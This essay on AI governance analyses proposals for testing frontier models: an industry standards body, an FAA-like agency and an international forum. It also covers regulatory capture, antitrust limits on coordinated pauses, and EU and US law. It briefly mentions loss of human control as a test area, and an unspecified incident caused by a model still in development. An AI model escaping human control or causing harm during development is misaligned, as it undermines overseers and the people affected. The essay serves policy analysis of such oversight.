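A standards body would do several jobs that nobody does reliably now. It would have the staff and budget to update benchmarks, whereas four of the five benchmark developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed had no plans to update theirs. It could also keep test questions secret from every company, which is necessary for a fair comparison of perplexity.

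The second step looks the weakest. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in one scaffold than in another, so with a threshold between those scores, the choice of scaffold would determine whether the model counted as frontier-class or was exempt. The body would have to specify the whole protocol, run it on any model that might qualify, and try seriously to elicit the model's full capabilities. Otherwise a developer could avoid the review by testing its own model badly. Hassabis thinks developers will want the label because it carries prestige. That may be true of a startup looking for investors, but it seems less likely for a company whose launch the review would delay.

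### An agency or an international forum

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* avoids this difficulty by proposing to cover every model trained with computing power above a threshold. An agency can check computing power more easily than a benchmark score, but the threshold would exclude a dangerous model trained with less.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly. A qualified third party would have to test each covered model in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, with protections against political favouritism.

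Amodei leaves open who would do the testing. A government agency could do it all, or the government could authorise and inspect several private evaluators. An agency would probably settle on one protocol, with whatever blind spots it has. Private evaluators could use different tests and catch one another's mistakes, but developers would be tempted to hire the most lenient. The government could limit this by sending every evaluator the same model with a known dangerous ability and withdrawing the licence of any that missed it. Medical laboratories in the US already have to pass a similar check on samples with known contents.

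David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, rejects the idea of such an agency. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that testing would involve long waits and that the US would be at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same limits.

The length of the queue depends mostly on staffing. Suppose eight models a year arrive at random times and one team spends 30 days on each. A model would then wait about 29 days on average before its review began. A second team would cut the average wait to about two days. The concern about China is harder to address with funding. A rule that covers every model sold in the US would apply to Chinese developers there too, but it wouldn't slow their work at home.

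OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies, countries and safety standards. Axios compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. AI company heads had already discussed a forum in June with leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* cites an OpenAI official as saying that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair.

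The IAEA's inspectors work under treaties, while the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis, makes recommendations that its members can ignore. Altman's forum would instead apply pressure by making access to frontier models and markets conditional on compliance. That pressure would be strong on a country that buys its AI from American companies and much weaker on one with its own leading developers.

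| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing body it resembles** | FINRA | FAA | IAEA |
| **Who tests or certifies** | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A federal agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises | A US-led international forum |
| **When it binds** | After a voluntary period | From the first day | When a company or country wants access |
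| **What failure costs** | The US market, once the rules are mandatory | A government order can stop the release | Access to frontier models and markets |

Many governments also want binding rules. On 22 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). An article for Brookings calls Hassabis's earlier proposal for a standards body "obviously self-serving", because companies would rather face one set of rules than many, but still advises the G7 to accept it and make the standards enforceable.

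### Where the companies' own talks stand

In July, a government-backed version of FINRA for AI looked possible. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal along those lines, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

In September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been holding their own talks. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two to create a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

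The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. By late September they were planning to go ahead without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's account that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has said publicly how it would enforce its standards. As of early December, the companies had apparently not announced a launch date, a chief executive or any rules.

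The White House has set deadlines for the voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

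None of these commitments specifies a test or sets a deadline for the auditors' work. Six companies could each hire an auditor that uses a different protocol and still meet their commitments. A standards authority that certified auditors could fill this gap, provided Meta, NVIDIA and xAI accepted rules that three of their competitors had written.

### What FINRA's record suggests

Although FINRA is called a self-regulator, US law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Hassabis's plan would eventually have similar features. The companies' own plan, as reported, has neither a legal duty to join nor a government supervisor, so FINRA's successes would be weak evidence of how that plan would perform.

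FINRA's failures are more relevant. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), also oversaw the Nasdaq stock market, where share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to police its dealers, who had too much influence over it.

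Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that regulates it. It happened at the NASD even though the NASD had a government supervisor. The pricing was exposed because outside economists could analyse the data. An AI standards body would keep its best tests secret, for good reasons, so outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the body was lenient. The SEC could at least order the NASD to reform, but nobody would have that power over an unsupervised authority that became lenient with its founders.

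A self-regulator can also miss dangers at the edge of its authority. FINRA's own 2009 review found that between 2003 and 2005 it had received credible warnings from at least five sources about the financier Allen Stanford, who was running a huge fraud. Staff hesitated partly because they weren't sure FINRA's rules covered his offshore certificates of deposit. A body that reviews AI models only before release would have a similar gap, because a model can cause an incident while still in development, as the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face incident did.

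Government agencies make such mistakes too. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff without uncovering his fraud. FINRA's record is therefore a good reason to want supervision and published data, but a weak reason to prefer an agency to a supervised self-regulator.

Capture can also produce rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers don't. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the same charge against Amodei's plan and compares it to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for their generic competitors.

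Suppose a review costs a developer $5 million in staff time and computing. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Hassabis's exemption would cover most small companies, because few of them train a frontier-class model. The few that do train one spend far more than $5 million on it. But a small company that retrains somebody else's open model could cross the threshold and need a full review.

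FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023, at least partly because of mergers and a shift towards other kinds of financial firm, so the decline isn't good evidence that the rules drove small brokers out. FINRA reserves three board seats for small firms, and Hassabis would likewise give open-source developers a voice. With a few seats, smaller members can raise problems that large companies might otherwise overlook, but the large companies can still outvote them.

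Another difference is that FINRA mostly checks whether firms have followed rules on things people know how to measure, such as prices and customers' money. An AI standards body would first have to work out how to measure honesty or loss of control, and extra authority wouldn't help it do that.

### Why companies can agree on a test more safely than on a pause

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, meaning they accept no justification for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example.

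Companies that only agree to run the same test can still decide what to release and when. Customers benefit because they can compare products, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. A 2004 law also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to standards organisations, but it doesn't extend that protection to participating companies.

Companies can break the law by using a shared test to shut out a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the US National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. AI developers could face a similar claim if, without a good safety reason, they chose a test that open models were bound to fail.

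A pause is much riskier because it is an agreement to stop developing or releasing products. Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk grows as developers commit more firmly. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability test stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem.

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
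- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it per se.

The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed. Courts might not accept safety as a defence. When engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

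A shared test starts to resemble a pause when companies also agree not to release any model that fails it. Such an agreement could violate antitrust law, which is a strong practical reason to want government oversight. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, an agreement on prices, were exempt from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A standards authority without a government supervisor couldn't count on that exemption, so the companies may have lost legal protection as well as credibility when the executive order stalled.

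The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit concerns the pace of development, not testing, but it supports Felstead's warning that companies may face years in court, and triple damages if they lose, and that this prospect can discourage cooperation that might turn out to be legal.

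Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because rivals could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. He prefers a narrow mechanism with conditions. A law requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would avoid the antitrust problem more cleanly, because companies would be complying with the law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop.

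For common tests, guidance is probably enough. A coordinated limit on pace would need much firmer protection, most likely from Congress.

### How law already borrows from voluntary practice

The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice call for valid, reproducible and state-of-the-art evaluations but leave the choice of test to developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).

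To decide whether a developer's testing falls short of the state of the art, the Commission would naturally compare it with what other developers, institutes and evaluators do. A voluntary protocol can therefore gain legal force without a law that requires it. So can a poor protocol, because if every developer settles for a weak test, each can cite the others as evidence that it meets the norm. The Commission can guard against this by using its power to run its own evaluations, as long as it has the staff and computing resources.

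In the US, federal testing before release began as a request. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invited developers to share new models early with federal officials, mainly so that the government could prepare for the models' ability to find security flaws. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the voluntary review period was cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 in the final version. Thirty days is plenty for automated hacking tests, but probably too short for a study in which beginners attempt weeks of laboratory work. Hassabis's plan has the same limit. A short review period can therefore shape a protocol by ruling out slower tests.

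Cooperation under the order was voluntary, but the freeze on Anthropic's models came the same month. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would have known that the government had other ways to delay a launch.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they assign the testing differently.

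| Proposal | Who would test | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet safety standards that the government sets |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent verification organisations | Go through evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |

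The SAFE AI Act would come closest to creating a governing body. One set of government evaluators would test every company's models before internal use and again before release, so they could compare results and find out why two scores differed. But they would also be a single point of failure. The other two bills would allow more variety, but the regulator would have to stop developers from choosing verifiers for their leniency.

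The SAFE AI Act would also allow the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow. This would largely remove the antitrust problem because companies would be following an order. To enforce such a limit, the Center would need an agreed measure of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange over perplexity suggests that even two willing companies would find it hard to agree on one.

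Laws can also split a protocol into variants. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors inside AI companies. A developer could eventually face one official test in Brussels, another in Washington and a third in Sacramento, unless the authorities accepted each other's results. The joint exercises that government institutes have run since 2024 would help authorities prepare to do so, because one can safely rely on another's score only if it knows how the score was produced.

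Congress would also have to act quickly. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks the best models can complete would double five times in that time.
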